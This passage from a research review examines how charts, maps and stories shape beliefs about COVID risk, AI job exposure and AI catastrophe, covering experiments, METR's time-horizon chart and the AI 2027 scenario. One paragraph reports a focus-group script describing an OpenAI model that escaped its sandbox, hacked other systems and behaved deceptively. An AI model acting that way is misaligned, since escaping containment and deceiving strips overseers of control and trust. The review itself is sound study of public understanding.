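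Learning only their own risk made people 9 percentage points (28%) less likely to finish the video about older people. It did not reduce their donations or their interest in protecting themselves. When participants also learned the risk to older people, they finished the video at the same rate as the group that received no information. They were also 6.6 percentage points more likely to donate than that group, although this result was only borderline significant (p = .089).

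The researchers also tested a more personal version, in which participants named an older relative or friend and saw the death rate for that person's age. It seemed to raise interest in the video more than the general figure did (10 points compared with 5), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .21). As in the immunity experiment, giving people the figure they lacked mattered more than presenting it in an emotional way.

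Accurate beliefs conflicted with useful caution because young adults learned that their own risk was tiny but still underestimated the risk to their grandparents, which left them with less reason to be careful than before. A display showing both risks would be more accurate and would apparently avoid this harm. That will not work where people exaggerate every risk. A government might then have to choose between accuracy and caution, though it would lose public trust if people discovered that it had deliberately left a mistake uncorrected.

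Correction was also far from complete. In a follow-up with 193 people, Abel and colleagues showed some participants the true rates before they made their estimates and others afterwards. Those who had already seen the figures, but only for their own age, estimated the death rate for people under 40 at just under 2% on average, compared with 4% for those who had not yet seen them. Even the informed group's estimate was about ten times the true figure of 0.2%. Few participants said the information was irrelevant or not credible.

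Many people did not notice how wrong they had been. When asked how the true figures compared with what they had thought, 43% said the two were about the same, although their estimates for people under 50 averaged about ten times the real rate. Perhaps they thought of both 0.2% and 2% as "low". Among people who saw only their own age group's risk and said it was higher than they had expected, 72% had overestimated it.

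These impressions predicted participants' behavior better than their actual errors did. Participants who thought the news was worse than expected, or who felt dread on reading it, gave more and watched more of the videos. A display that prints a guess beside the true figure may therefore also need to state the comparison in words, such as "Your guess was ten times too high."

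## What do maps of AI's effect on jobs lead people to believe?

Accuracy feedback requires a trustworthy figure, and nobody has one for the number of jobs that artificial intelligence will eliminate. Designers therefore map exposure, the extent to which AI could perform or alter an occupation's tasks. Many readers mistake exposure scores for forecasts of job losses.

### A map made on a Saturday morning

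In mid-March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, posted an interactive map of the American labour market. It divided 143 million jobs into 342 occupations and drew each as a rectangle sized by its number of workers. Colour showed each occupation's exposure to AI on a scale from 0 to 10.

*Which Jobs are at Risk From AI?*, a note from the Indian think tank CSEP, reports that Google's language model Gemini Flash scored each occupation by rating its Bureau of Labor Statistics description against a written guide. Karpathy's *US Job Market Visualizer* includes the full guide. The scores are meant to reflect how much AI will "reshape" each occupation, but because the guide treats digital work as the key signal, they come close to measuring how much of a job is done on a screen. Under the guide, any job that someone could do entirely on a computer at home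 should score at least 7. Its examples range from roofers (0 to 1) through registered nurses (4 to 5) and software developers (8 to 9) to data entry clerks (10).

Scores rose with pay. The average was 4.9 across all jobs, 6.7 for occupations paying over $100,000 a year and 3.4 for those paying under $35,000 (Ma, 2026, *An OpenAI cofounder ‘vibe coded’ an analysis*). CSEP found that 34.3% of all jobs were in occupations scoring 7 or more.

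The scores were rough. The guide lists accountants as an example of a 6 or 7, but CSEP reports that they scored 8. CSEP found that the ranking broadly agreed with formal economic studies of exposure. This agreement is only limited support for the scores, because a language model was probably trained on text about such studies, and CSEP warns that models' judgments often repeat familiar narratives.

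The map spread quickly online, where many people took it as a forecast of disaster for white-collar workers. Karpathy removed it on the Sunday, calling it a two-hour project that people had "wildly misinterpreted". He added that the scores had "no bearing on what actually happens to these occupations" (quoted in Tangermann, *OpenAI Cofounder Deletes Controversial Analysis*). Tangermann's article still concluded that white-collar jobs faced an existential threat. Noqta's *Karpathy Releases Interactive AI Job Exposure Map Scoring 342 U.S. Occupations*, a bot-written article, told readers that a score of 10 meant "fully replaceable".

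In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas describes the general mistake, which is to hear that a job is "80% exposed" and picture 80% of it disappearing. However, all this evidence comes from headlines and social media posts. Nobody seems to have surveyed the map's viewers about what they thought a score of 9 meant, so it is unclear how common the mistake was among viewers who posted nothing.

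Karpathy's design is probably partly to blame. His guide told the model to consider whether AI would make each worker "so productive that fewer are needed", which is a reason to expect job losses. The project's website warned against reading the scores as job losses, but Imas notes that people on X, the social network, largely ignored the warning. As with Georgia's map of case counts, the picture showed something different from what most viewers wanted to know.

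By 26 March the site was back. It now has a warning that it is "not a report, a paper, or a serious economic publication" and that a high score does not predict that a job will disappear. Its example is software developers, who score 9 even though demand for software could grow as each developer becomes more productive. The scores don't account for that growth in demand, for regulation or for any preference for human workers. Viewers can also recolour the rectangles by the government's projected job growth. Nobody has tested whether the new warning changes how people read the colours.

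### Earlier numbers with the same problem

The best-known figure of this kind is a 2013 estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation. Golin and Rauh (2022) explain in *The Impact of Fear of Automation* that the two researchers labelled some occupations by hand and extrapolated to the rest. Frey and Osborne asked whether computer-controlled equipment could do an occupation's tasks, given enough data, but not whether employers would buy the equipment or how many people they would hire afterwards.

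Even as a measure of what is technically possible, 47% may be far too high. *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, 2023) cites a 2016 study that looked at individual jobs instead of whole occupations. That study put only about 9% of American workers in jobs with an automation risk above 70%. People with the same job title do different things, and many have some tasks that a machine can't handle.

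In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a comparison of the tasks AI could do with the tasks people were using it for. Language models could in theory handle 94% of computer and mathematical workers' tasks, but Claude covered only 33% in observed professional use, according to *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace* (Angelo, 2026). The researchers attributed the gap to legal limits, missing software and the need for people to check the work. They counted only the use of Claude, so workers' total use of AI was presumably higher.

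The researchers drew the comparison as a radar chart, with a small red area for actual use inside a large blue one for feasible use. The chart exaggerates the gap because it shows each percentage as a distance from the centre, and area grows with the square of distance. If the figures were 33% and 94% in every direction, actual use would be 35% of feasible use, but the red area would be only 12% of the blue one. Peter Walker of the company Carta redrew the chart as bars, which avoids the problem.

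Readers who judged by area would therefore have underestimated how much people already used AI. The article containing the chart instead encouraged them to overestimate AI's effect on jobs, with a headline calling a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" absolutely possible. The researchers had named that scenario to show that their method would clearly detect unemployment doubling from 3% to 6% in the most exposed quarter of occupations. They had found no such increase.

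### Why exposure is not job loss

Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers and AI lets each of them produce 25% more. The price falls by 20% (1 / 1.25 = 0.8) if labour is the only cost, wages stay the same, and firms pass on the whole saving. The effect on jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 0.5%.

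| Price elasticity of demand | Change in sales | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +11.8% | 89,400 |
| 1 | +25.0% | 100,000 |
| 1.5 | +39.8% | 111,800 |

An exposure map would give an occupation the same colour whatever the elasticity of demand for its output. If the occupation started with 100,000 workers and AI raised output per worker by 25%, the number of workers needed would be 100,000 × 1.25^(e − 1), where e is the elasticity. If AI doubled output per worker instead, the 1.25 would become 2, and the occupation would have 70,700 jobs at an elasticity of 0.5 and 141,400 at an elasticity of 1.5. A darker rectangle may therefore mean a bigger change without showing its direction.

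The example leaves out that firms may keep some of the saving as profit, and that elasticity can fall once customers have all they want of a product. Someone who knew the elasticity for each occupation could draw a map of expected job changes, but economists rarely know it for a product that has just become much cheaper.

Imas argues that the number of tasks in a job matters too. In a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, the quality of a worker's output is the product of the quality of each task, so one badly done task spoils the whole output. Suppose a worker divides 40 hours equally among four tasks, and quality is proportional to the time spent. If a machine takes over two tasks and does them as well as the worker did, the worker can spend 20 hours on each of the others, which doubles their quality and makes total output four times as large. If the machine did its two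 tasks only half as well, total output would be the same as before.

Few real tasks improve that much with extra time, but the model shows how automating part of a job can make the worker more valuable. The opposite happens when a job has only one or two main tasks. Long-haul truck drivers mostly drive, so reliable self-driving trucks could replace them. Firms have a strong incentive to invest in these trucks because they would save the driver's whole wage. Yet standard exposure measures rate management consultants as far more exposed than truck drivers.

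One reader, commenting on Imas's essay, argues that a firm has little reason to automate one task out of twenty but a strong reason to automate the last one left. Workers in complex jobs could therefore become steadily more valuable and then lose their jobs all at once. If that is right, years of good employment figures would not show that an occupation was safe.

### Can exposure scores predict anything?

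In *Predicting AI job exposure*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans doubts that anyone can forecast which jobs AI will affect, and proposes checking any forecasting method against past technologies. For a century, companies automated accounting with calculating machines, mainframes and spreadsheets, yet the number of accountants kept rising. Firms did more analysis because it became cheaper, and new regulations created extra work.

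The internet barely changed what makes a good journalist, but it destroyed newspapers' local monopoly on classified advertising, which paid journalists' salaries. Evans also doubts that anyone rating occupations by "smartphone exposure" in 2005 would have listed taxi drivers, who later had to compete with Uber.

Evans accepts that repetitive clerical jobs are probably the most exposed overall, but he objects that nobody knows whether the exceptions outnumber the cases that fit. That is a good reason to distrust a score for a single occupation. But Evans picked his examples because they are surprising, so a fair test would compare scores with later employment across all occupations.

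The few comparisons of such risk scores with later employment give mixed results. Lergetporer and colleagues cite research in which a German measure of automatable tasks helped predict employment growth. In the United States, occupations that Frey and Osborne's method put at high or moderate risk had weaker employment between 2019 and 2024 than those it put at low risk. But during that period the pandemic hit many restaurant and shop jobs that the method rates as risky. Over the same years, employment and wages grew in occupations with high scores for AI applicability.

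Exposure scores may therefore be of some use for judging which occupations are more likely to lose jobs, but they cannot be used to estimate how many jobs will be lost, because no score from 0 to 10 corresponds to a percentage of jobs lost.

### What has happened to jobs so far

Employment data are the obvious benchmark, although they cover only a few years. Angelo reports that Anthropic's researchers found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers. They did find that young people were getting jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, though this result was barely statistically significant. A similar study found a 16% fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs. The damage so far, if AI caused it, seems to fall on people trying to enter these occupations rather than on those already in them.

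In a 2026 survey, American workers on average put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. That is about the same as their usual chance of losing a job for any reason over a similar period, so AI would have to roughly double job losses, or cause nearly all of them, for that estimate to be right. Data on job postings and layoffs did not support these fears as of mid-2026, but the two years are not over, and AI models have improved since.

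Workers' worries about AI also resemble the maps, with more concern among white-collar workers. *What is Work For?* (2026) reports that 40% of white-collar workers were concerned about AI replacing them, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. By contrast, when Golin and Rauh surveyed American workers in spring 2022, less educated workers thought they were more likely to lose their jobs to automation, and people in food preparation and serving gave the highest estimate of any occupation, 47%. The surveys asked different questions, and people may have learned about white-collar exposure from using chatbots at work rather than from any map.

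### Telling workers how exposed they are

Lergetporer and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to showing people an exposure score. In May and June 2022 they asked 3,012 employed Germans what share of the core tasks in their occupation a machine could do, then compared the answers with expert ratings from a German government research institute. Of the respondents, 67.5% guessed too low, 21.4% too high, and the rest were within five percentage points of the expert rating.

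The researchers then showed a randomly chosen group the expert figure for their own occupation, as a sentence and a graphic, and asked everyone about the tasks in their own job.

| Share of tasks that machines could do | Occupation's expert rating (median) | Own job, people not given the figure (average) | Own job, people given the figure (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automatable occupations | 75% | 30% | 43% |
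| Less automatable occupations | 25% | 23% | 21% |

Without the figure, the beliefs of workers in the two kinds of occupation differed by only about 7 points, but seeing it widened the gap to about 23. As with the sorting map in the county example, beliefs rose where the rating was high and fell slightly where it was low. Many workers in highly automatable occupations still believed that machines could do far less of their work than the experts had said. Some may have been right, since their own duties could differ from those typical of their occupation. The ratings also reflected technology as of 2019, before ChatGPT.

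The figure also made people more worried about their future at work, by 0.10 standard deviations on average and 0.16 in highly automatable occupations. Much of the increase in those occupations came from people agreeing more strongly that their job would no longer exist in a few years. The researchers had told participants only what share of tasks a machine could do, so some of them inferred job loss from exposure, as readers of Karpathy's map apparently did. The inference has some basis, because the measure has helped to predict employment growth, but it goes beyond what participants were told.

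People can underestimate how many tasks AI could do while overestimating their chance of losing their job to it. A display that corrects the first mistake could make the second one worse.

In this case the worry may have been useful. People in highly automatable occupations who saw the figure put their chance of taking further training in the next two years 4.6 points higher than those who didn't, from a starting point of 37.6%. Their stated chance of retraining for another occupation rose by 5.2 points, but they were no more likely to choose a less automatable one, perhaps because they knew only their own score. Their views on policy, including compulsory training, didn't change either. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) found a proportionally smaller effect among German tax advisers, where information about automation made firms about 5 points more likely to plan staff training, from 76%.

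Golin and Rauh's information led to different responses. They asked 4,284 American workers to estimate their chance of losing their job to automation within ten years, and the average estimate was about 35%. Half of the workers then saw a figure for their own kind of work beside their estimate, with red or green marking whether the figure was higher or lower. The figure was only the average guess of workers in similar occupations in a 2020 survey, although the display resembled the accuracy feedback in the COVID-19 experiments. The researchers told some workers that the figure came from expert economists at Oxford and others that it came from people like themselves.

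People who learned of a risk at least 50 points above their own guess wanted average income tax to be about 4 percentage points higher and were about 9 points more likely to say they would join a union. Their plans to retrain or switch occupations did not change. The source's supposed expertise made no significant difference. Since the "expert" estimates were really other workers' guesses, the experiment also shows that an unverified number can shift political views when a display presents it as a correction.

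The contrast with the German results on training may come from the message. Someone who learns that machines could do most of their tasks might respond by learning new ones, while someone who learns that they will probably lose their job might want protection from the state or a union. But the studies took place in different countries, and Germany has a large, subsidised training system, so the message may not be the reason.

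### Stories, dates and videos

Other researchers have tried general messages instead of personal figures. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Before any message, about two-thirds of the control group expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Only 24% knew that chatbots work by prediction.

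The researchers gave some people a fictitious politician's statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. No statement significantly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own job. The optimistic and balanced statements made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition on the subject, while the pessimistic one had no significant effect. About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again, and the differences in policy views had disappeared.

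Making job losses seem nearer also had little effect. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a March 2024 study of 2,440 American adults, in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told separate groups that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The forecasts barely changed people's beliefs about when jobs would go or their views on policy. Only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about losing a job. The researchers suggest that people found the distant date more credible.

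Telling Germans that research had found no overall employment losses from automation reduced their concern but did not change their plans at work, according to Lergetporer and colleagues' summary of a study by Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) add that the information had opposite effects on policy demands, depending on what people already believed about the future of work.

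None of these experiments tested whether a vivid display affects people differently from a plain one. Lergetporer and colleagues did not show any group the sentence without the graphic. Golin and Rauh did not vary the red and green. Battiston's team and Menon and Zhang used only text. Two other experiments used videos, which come closer to a vivid display, but neither gave another group the same information in a plain format. Battiston and colleagues describe one by Anelli and others, in which workers watched a language model perform the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, showed 2,000 managers videos about either productivity gains or lost jobs, with a placebo group for comparison.

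### The Citrini essay

A few weeks before Karpathy's map, a story that did not claim to be data apparently helped to move share prices. On Sunday 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published an essay called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written with Alap Shah. It imagined a near future in which AI agents replace huge numbers of white-collar workers, causing consumer spending to collapse. Turakhiya (2026), in *Viral '2028 Global Intelligence Crisis' Report Models Potential AI-Driven S&P 500 Crash*, reports that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls to 3,500 in the scenario. The essay stated that it was not a prediction.

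Share prices fell on the Monday, and IBM lost 13%, its worst day in two decades (Opening Bell Daily). Commentators disagreed about how much the essay contributed. *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down* (DePorre, 2026) called it the primary reason for the selling. TheStreet Pro also blamed President Trump's efforts to preserve tariffs, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) described the dip as possibly the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

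No experiment separates the essay's effect on prices from that of the tariffs. A fall in prices also doesn't show that investors believed the scenario, since some may have sold only because they expected others to sell. A vivid account could therefore move a market without changing many people's estimates of job loss.

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal later that week, which Lichtenberg (2026) covered in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. According to Ma's summary, Citadel said that job postings for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier and that daily use of generative AI at work was "unexpectedly stable". Citadel also argued that rapid automation would push up the price of computing power until people were cheaper than machines for some tasks.

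These figures are better evidence about jobs than an exposure score because they measure what employers are doing. They are evidence against the claim that the crisis had already begun. But job postings in one occupation in early 2026 cannot rule out a scenario set in 2028, and the limit on automation holds only if computing power remains scarce.

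## Do vivid accounts of AI catastrophe inform people or only alarm them?

Employment statistics will eventually show how many jobs AI has eliminated, but no such record exists for an AI catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control to machines. Researchers have tested how accounts of such outcomes affect public opinion, but mostly with stories, headlines and written arguments, so most of the evidence applies to charts and maps only by analogy.

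The closest experiment on a display is about facial recognition rather than catastrophe. *Atlas of AI Risks* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2025) had 140 Americans explore either an illustrated, animated atlas of 138 uses of the technology or a plainer dashboard. Of the atlas group, 53% agreed that the tool helped them understand both the risks and the benefits, compared with 32% of the dashboard group. The atlas group also spent longer exploring. But the atlas covered risks and benefits more evenly, so its visual style may not explain the difference, and the researchers did not test what people had learned. Such a test would have been hard to score reliably, because a language model generated the uses and their risks, and the people who checked them accepted 93% of the risks but agreed only weakly with one another.

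### Stories with a single victim

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises Tabi Ward's honours thesis on vividness. Ward's team wrote short stories about AI harms, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had one version about a single victim and another that gave statistics on the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

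Concern rose after every story, and it rose more after the single-victim versions (p = .016). In a sample this large, that p-value implies a difference of only about d = 0.1, which matches the small average advantage O'Keefe and Hoeken found for identifiable victims.

The post's text reports that participants rated the single-victim stories as more vivid than the statistical ones, but a figure caption reports the opposite. The analysis codes single-victim stories as 1 and statistical ones as 2, and finds an effect of −0.04 on concern through vividness. The negative sign could mean either that the statistical stories were less vivid and vividness raises concern, or that they were more vivid and vividness lowers concern. The caption fits only the second reading, which would reverse the post's advice. The caption also codes the two versions as 0 and 1, so someone probably swapped the labels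 when drawing the figure, but only the raw ratings could show which stories participants found more vivid.

Even if the text is right, the link between vividness and concern may not be causal, because the team randomly assigned the type of victim, not the vividness. Most of the stories came from news reports of present harms, though the most compelling one was an invented story about a future victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. One reader of the post doubted that the result would apply to extinction, because accounts of that danger seem to backfire when they become too specific.

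Ward's team did not ask anyone how likely they thought the harms were. The post leaves open whether more concern is good, and suggests that the television series *Chernobyl* may have made people too concerned about nuclear power.

### Arguments and the form of the question

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. People estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated it, and estimated the chance again.

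In the main poll, 65% of people gave the same answer twice, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. The average estimate started at 24%, with a median of 11%, and rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

The form of the question mattered more than that. Before anyone had seen an argument, people who chose from buttons showing ranges gave substantially lower probabilities than people who typed a number or moved a slider. Two of the buttons read "less than 1%" and "1–5%", which may have made low answers seem more acceptable. People who used the slider changed their answers more often in both directions, perhaps because they could not find the same spot again.

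One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, although it did little to raise their probability estimates. In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. So people's final estimates depended partly on whether they saw counterarguments, and hardly at all on which argument they read.

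The argument that did worst at raising estimates was that experts give human extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%. A commenter suggested that people who had already given a higher number lowered it towards the experts' figure. If so, the argument worked somewhat like accuracy feedback, although its figure was an opinion. AI Impacts calls the exercise "small and scrappy" and leaves careful analysis to others.

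### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

Critics often argue that warnings of extinction distract the public from harms that AI is already causing, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in one newspaper's style, so that the items differed in content more than in tone.

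The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower ratings of immediate harms. The second experiment came closest to showing that the headlines distract people from those harms. Ratings of how serious immediate harms would be fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after correction for the number of tests (p = .051). The third and largest experiment found a small, non-significant rise.

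This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people think bias or misinformation is trivial. It bears less on the critics' wider complaint, because a survey respondent can rate every danger as serious, while newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. Participants in all the groups also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, so the headlines raised concern about extinction without making it their top concern.

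In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans 15 questions each. Each question showed four messages drawn at random from a set of 18, and people picked the ones that would most and least move them to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs ranked highest on average, followed by messages about children, and messages about extinction ranked lowest. Among people aged 18 to 24, extinction ranked fourth of the six themes.

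This ranking shows only relative appeal. The extinction messages might still have moved people more than no message would. Each theme had only three messages, and one odd sentence about an AI therapist lowered the score of the whole mental health theme. The researchers, who work for campaigning and policy organisations, suggest that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to picture exponential growth, but they say they have no direct experimental evidence that either explains reactions to AI. They wanted to know what mobilises people, so a message about jobs could rank first even if it misled people about how many jobs will be lost.

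### Real incidents and live events

A real event seems to persuade people who discount warnings. The research firm Engagious tested scripts on focus groups of conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026 (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The July script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The August script instead described an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified and stopped seeing catastrophe as far-fetched.

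Engagious changed other parts of the script too, and a few focus groups cannot show how large the effect was. But unlike an invented story, the incident is evidence. Someone who learns that a model has broken out of a test environment has a reason to think that worse escapes are possible. The incident doesn't establish how much their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe should rise, and the participants had only horror and half-remembered films to go on. Several mentioned *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, perhaps because the script now referred to Hollywood.

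*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured a larger change. In March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people there, 89 completed surveys both before and after, choosing one of seven ranges for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies go largely unimpeded.

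| Earlier familiarity with the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Newcomers changed their estimates most, which would be expected if they were learning something, but also if they had no counterarguments. Two "experts" lowered their estimates.

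There was no control group, the audience had chosen to attend, and the speaker helped to write the paper. Some people may also have given a higher number after the talk to be polite. Kestin and Soares point out that people whose estimates changed also tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign of real learning, but a persuasive and mistaken talk would probably have the same effect.

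Whether the evening informed or alarmed its audience depends on the benchmark. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%, though the question did not assume that companies would be unimpeded. By that benchmark, the audience's estimates started far too high and moved further away, but if Soares is right, they moved towards the truth.

### The Doomsday Clock

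The best-known display of catastrophic risk, the Doomsday Clock, predates AI. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published it since 1947, with midnight representing global catastrophe. A board of experts resets the clock after discussing nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and new technologies, including AI. It stood at seven minutes to midnight in 1947, 17 minutes in 1991, as the Cold War ended, and 89 seconds by January 2025.

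No formula connects the hands of the Doomsday Clock to a probability, although the clock looks like a measurement. Moving the hands from seven minutes to 89 seconds before midnight brings them nearly five times closer, but nobody on the board that sets the clock claims to have shown that the danger is five times greater. A viewer who takes it for a countdown might expect disaster soon without knowing the time scale, and one who takes it for a probability has to invent a conversion. The clock also combines several dangers into one setting, so it cannot show how much of the change comes from AI.

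For the same reason, nobody can prove the Doomsday Clock wrong. It works as a symbol of the board's concern, and the *Bulletin* presents it as a metaphor. A viewer could learn from it that some well-informed people are more worried than they were, but not how likely any outcome is.

### METR's chart of task lengths

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a chart based on measurements in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The researchers estimate how long a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The model's "time horizon" is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%. The chart plots each model's time horizon, usually on a logarithmic axis, against its release date.

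One of the chart's lead authors lists common misreadings in a note published by METR (2026). A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours, since models usually finish tasks much faster than people. It also does not mean that anyone can safely hand over two-hour tasks, because the model fails half of them. The figure does not apply to all work either, as horizons for tasks that require looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

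Viewers also trust the dots too much. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released in late 2025, had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The interval for its successor, Opus 4.6, was 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few tasks left that could show the limits of the model's abilities. METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that even an expanded set of tasks was nearly exhausted.

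In METR's time horizon chart, the slope of the trend is more reliable than the height of any dot. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with various assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

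Equal steps up the chart differ in difficulty, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

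Even the slope depends on the years chosen. METR's note gives a long-run doubling time of six to seven months, but also reports that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, doubling every three and a half months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original chart's finding as four months. Over two years, horizons would grow about 11-fold with a seven-month doubling time and 64-fold with a four-month one.

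In November 2026, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A viewer who sees only the rising line on a chart would miss these weaknesses.

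The chart also does not measure danger. A model that can do a month of programming might be useful, harmful or both, and the line would look the same in each case. Anyone who reads the chart as a countdown to catastrophe is adding an assumption about what capable AI will do.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* makes that assumption explicit and turns it into a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published it as a website in April 2025. It narrates the following years month by month, as AI takes over programming and then AI research. It has two endings, and in one of them AI wipes out humanity. Charts beside the text change as the reader scrolls, so it is closer to a vivid data display than METR's chart or the clock.

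As a story, AI 2027 has to put each event on one date, and its title invites readers to treat 2027 as a prediction. A forecast would spread the probability over many years. METR's note describes how wide that spread can be in the timelines model from AI Futures, the group behind the scenario. The model depends on an assumption about how much easier each doubling of the time horizon will become, and there is little data on this. Changing that one number moves the arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

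Some of the scenario's early predictions could soon be checked. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the LessWrong forum, compared them with results from August 2025. The scenario had predicted a score of 85% that month on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, but the best model scored about 75%. Its steepest curve also reached an 80%-success horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, whereas OpenAI's new GPT-5 was at 25 minutes. The scenario was right about the direction, though. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and about six months later the low end of METR's range for Opus 4.6 was five hours.

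In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes a harsher comparison, using OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs in their own work. At an 80% success rate, an extrapolation of METR's chart gave time horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The *AI 2027* curve gave horizons 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's.

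Dividing one set of ratios by the other separates two gaps. The *AI 2027* curve is only about three times higher than the METR extrapolation. The larger gap, of 33 to 41 times, is between the extrapolated benchmark and messy work inside companies, and it doesn't depend on *AI 2027*. METR's note gives reasons to expect such a gap: its tasks are self-contained and easy to grade, and companies train models on similar tasks. The internal company figures are also limited, because staff choose which jobs to give to AI.

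Trippenbach and colleagues worry about the opposite failure, that readers who cannot picture exponential growth will dismiss the scenario as unrealistic. No experiment has shown which reaction is more common. Researchers could easily assign people at random to see the full story, its charts alone or a table of the authors' probabilities by year, then ask each group when it expects automated programmers.

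### Judging accuracy without a benchmark

That experiment would show how far each version changed people's judgments, but not whether it made them more accurate. The chance of an AI catastrophe can't be calculated from past frequencies, and experts disagree too much to supply a reliable figure. In the 2023 survey the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least worried. They may be less worried because they don't know the arguments, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them.

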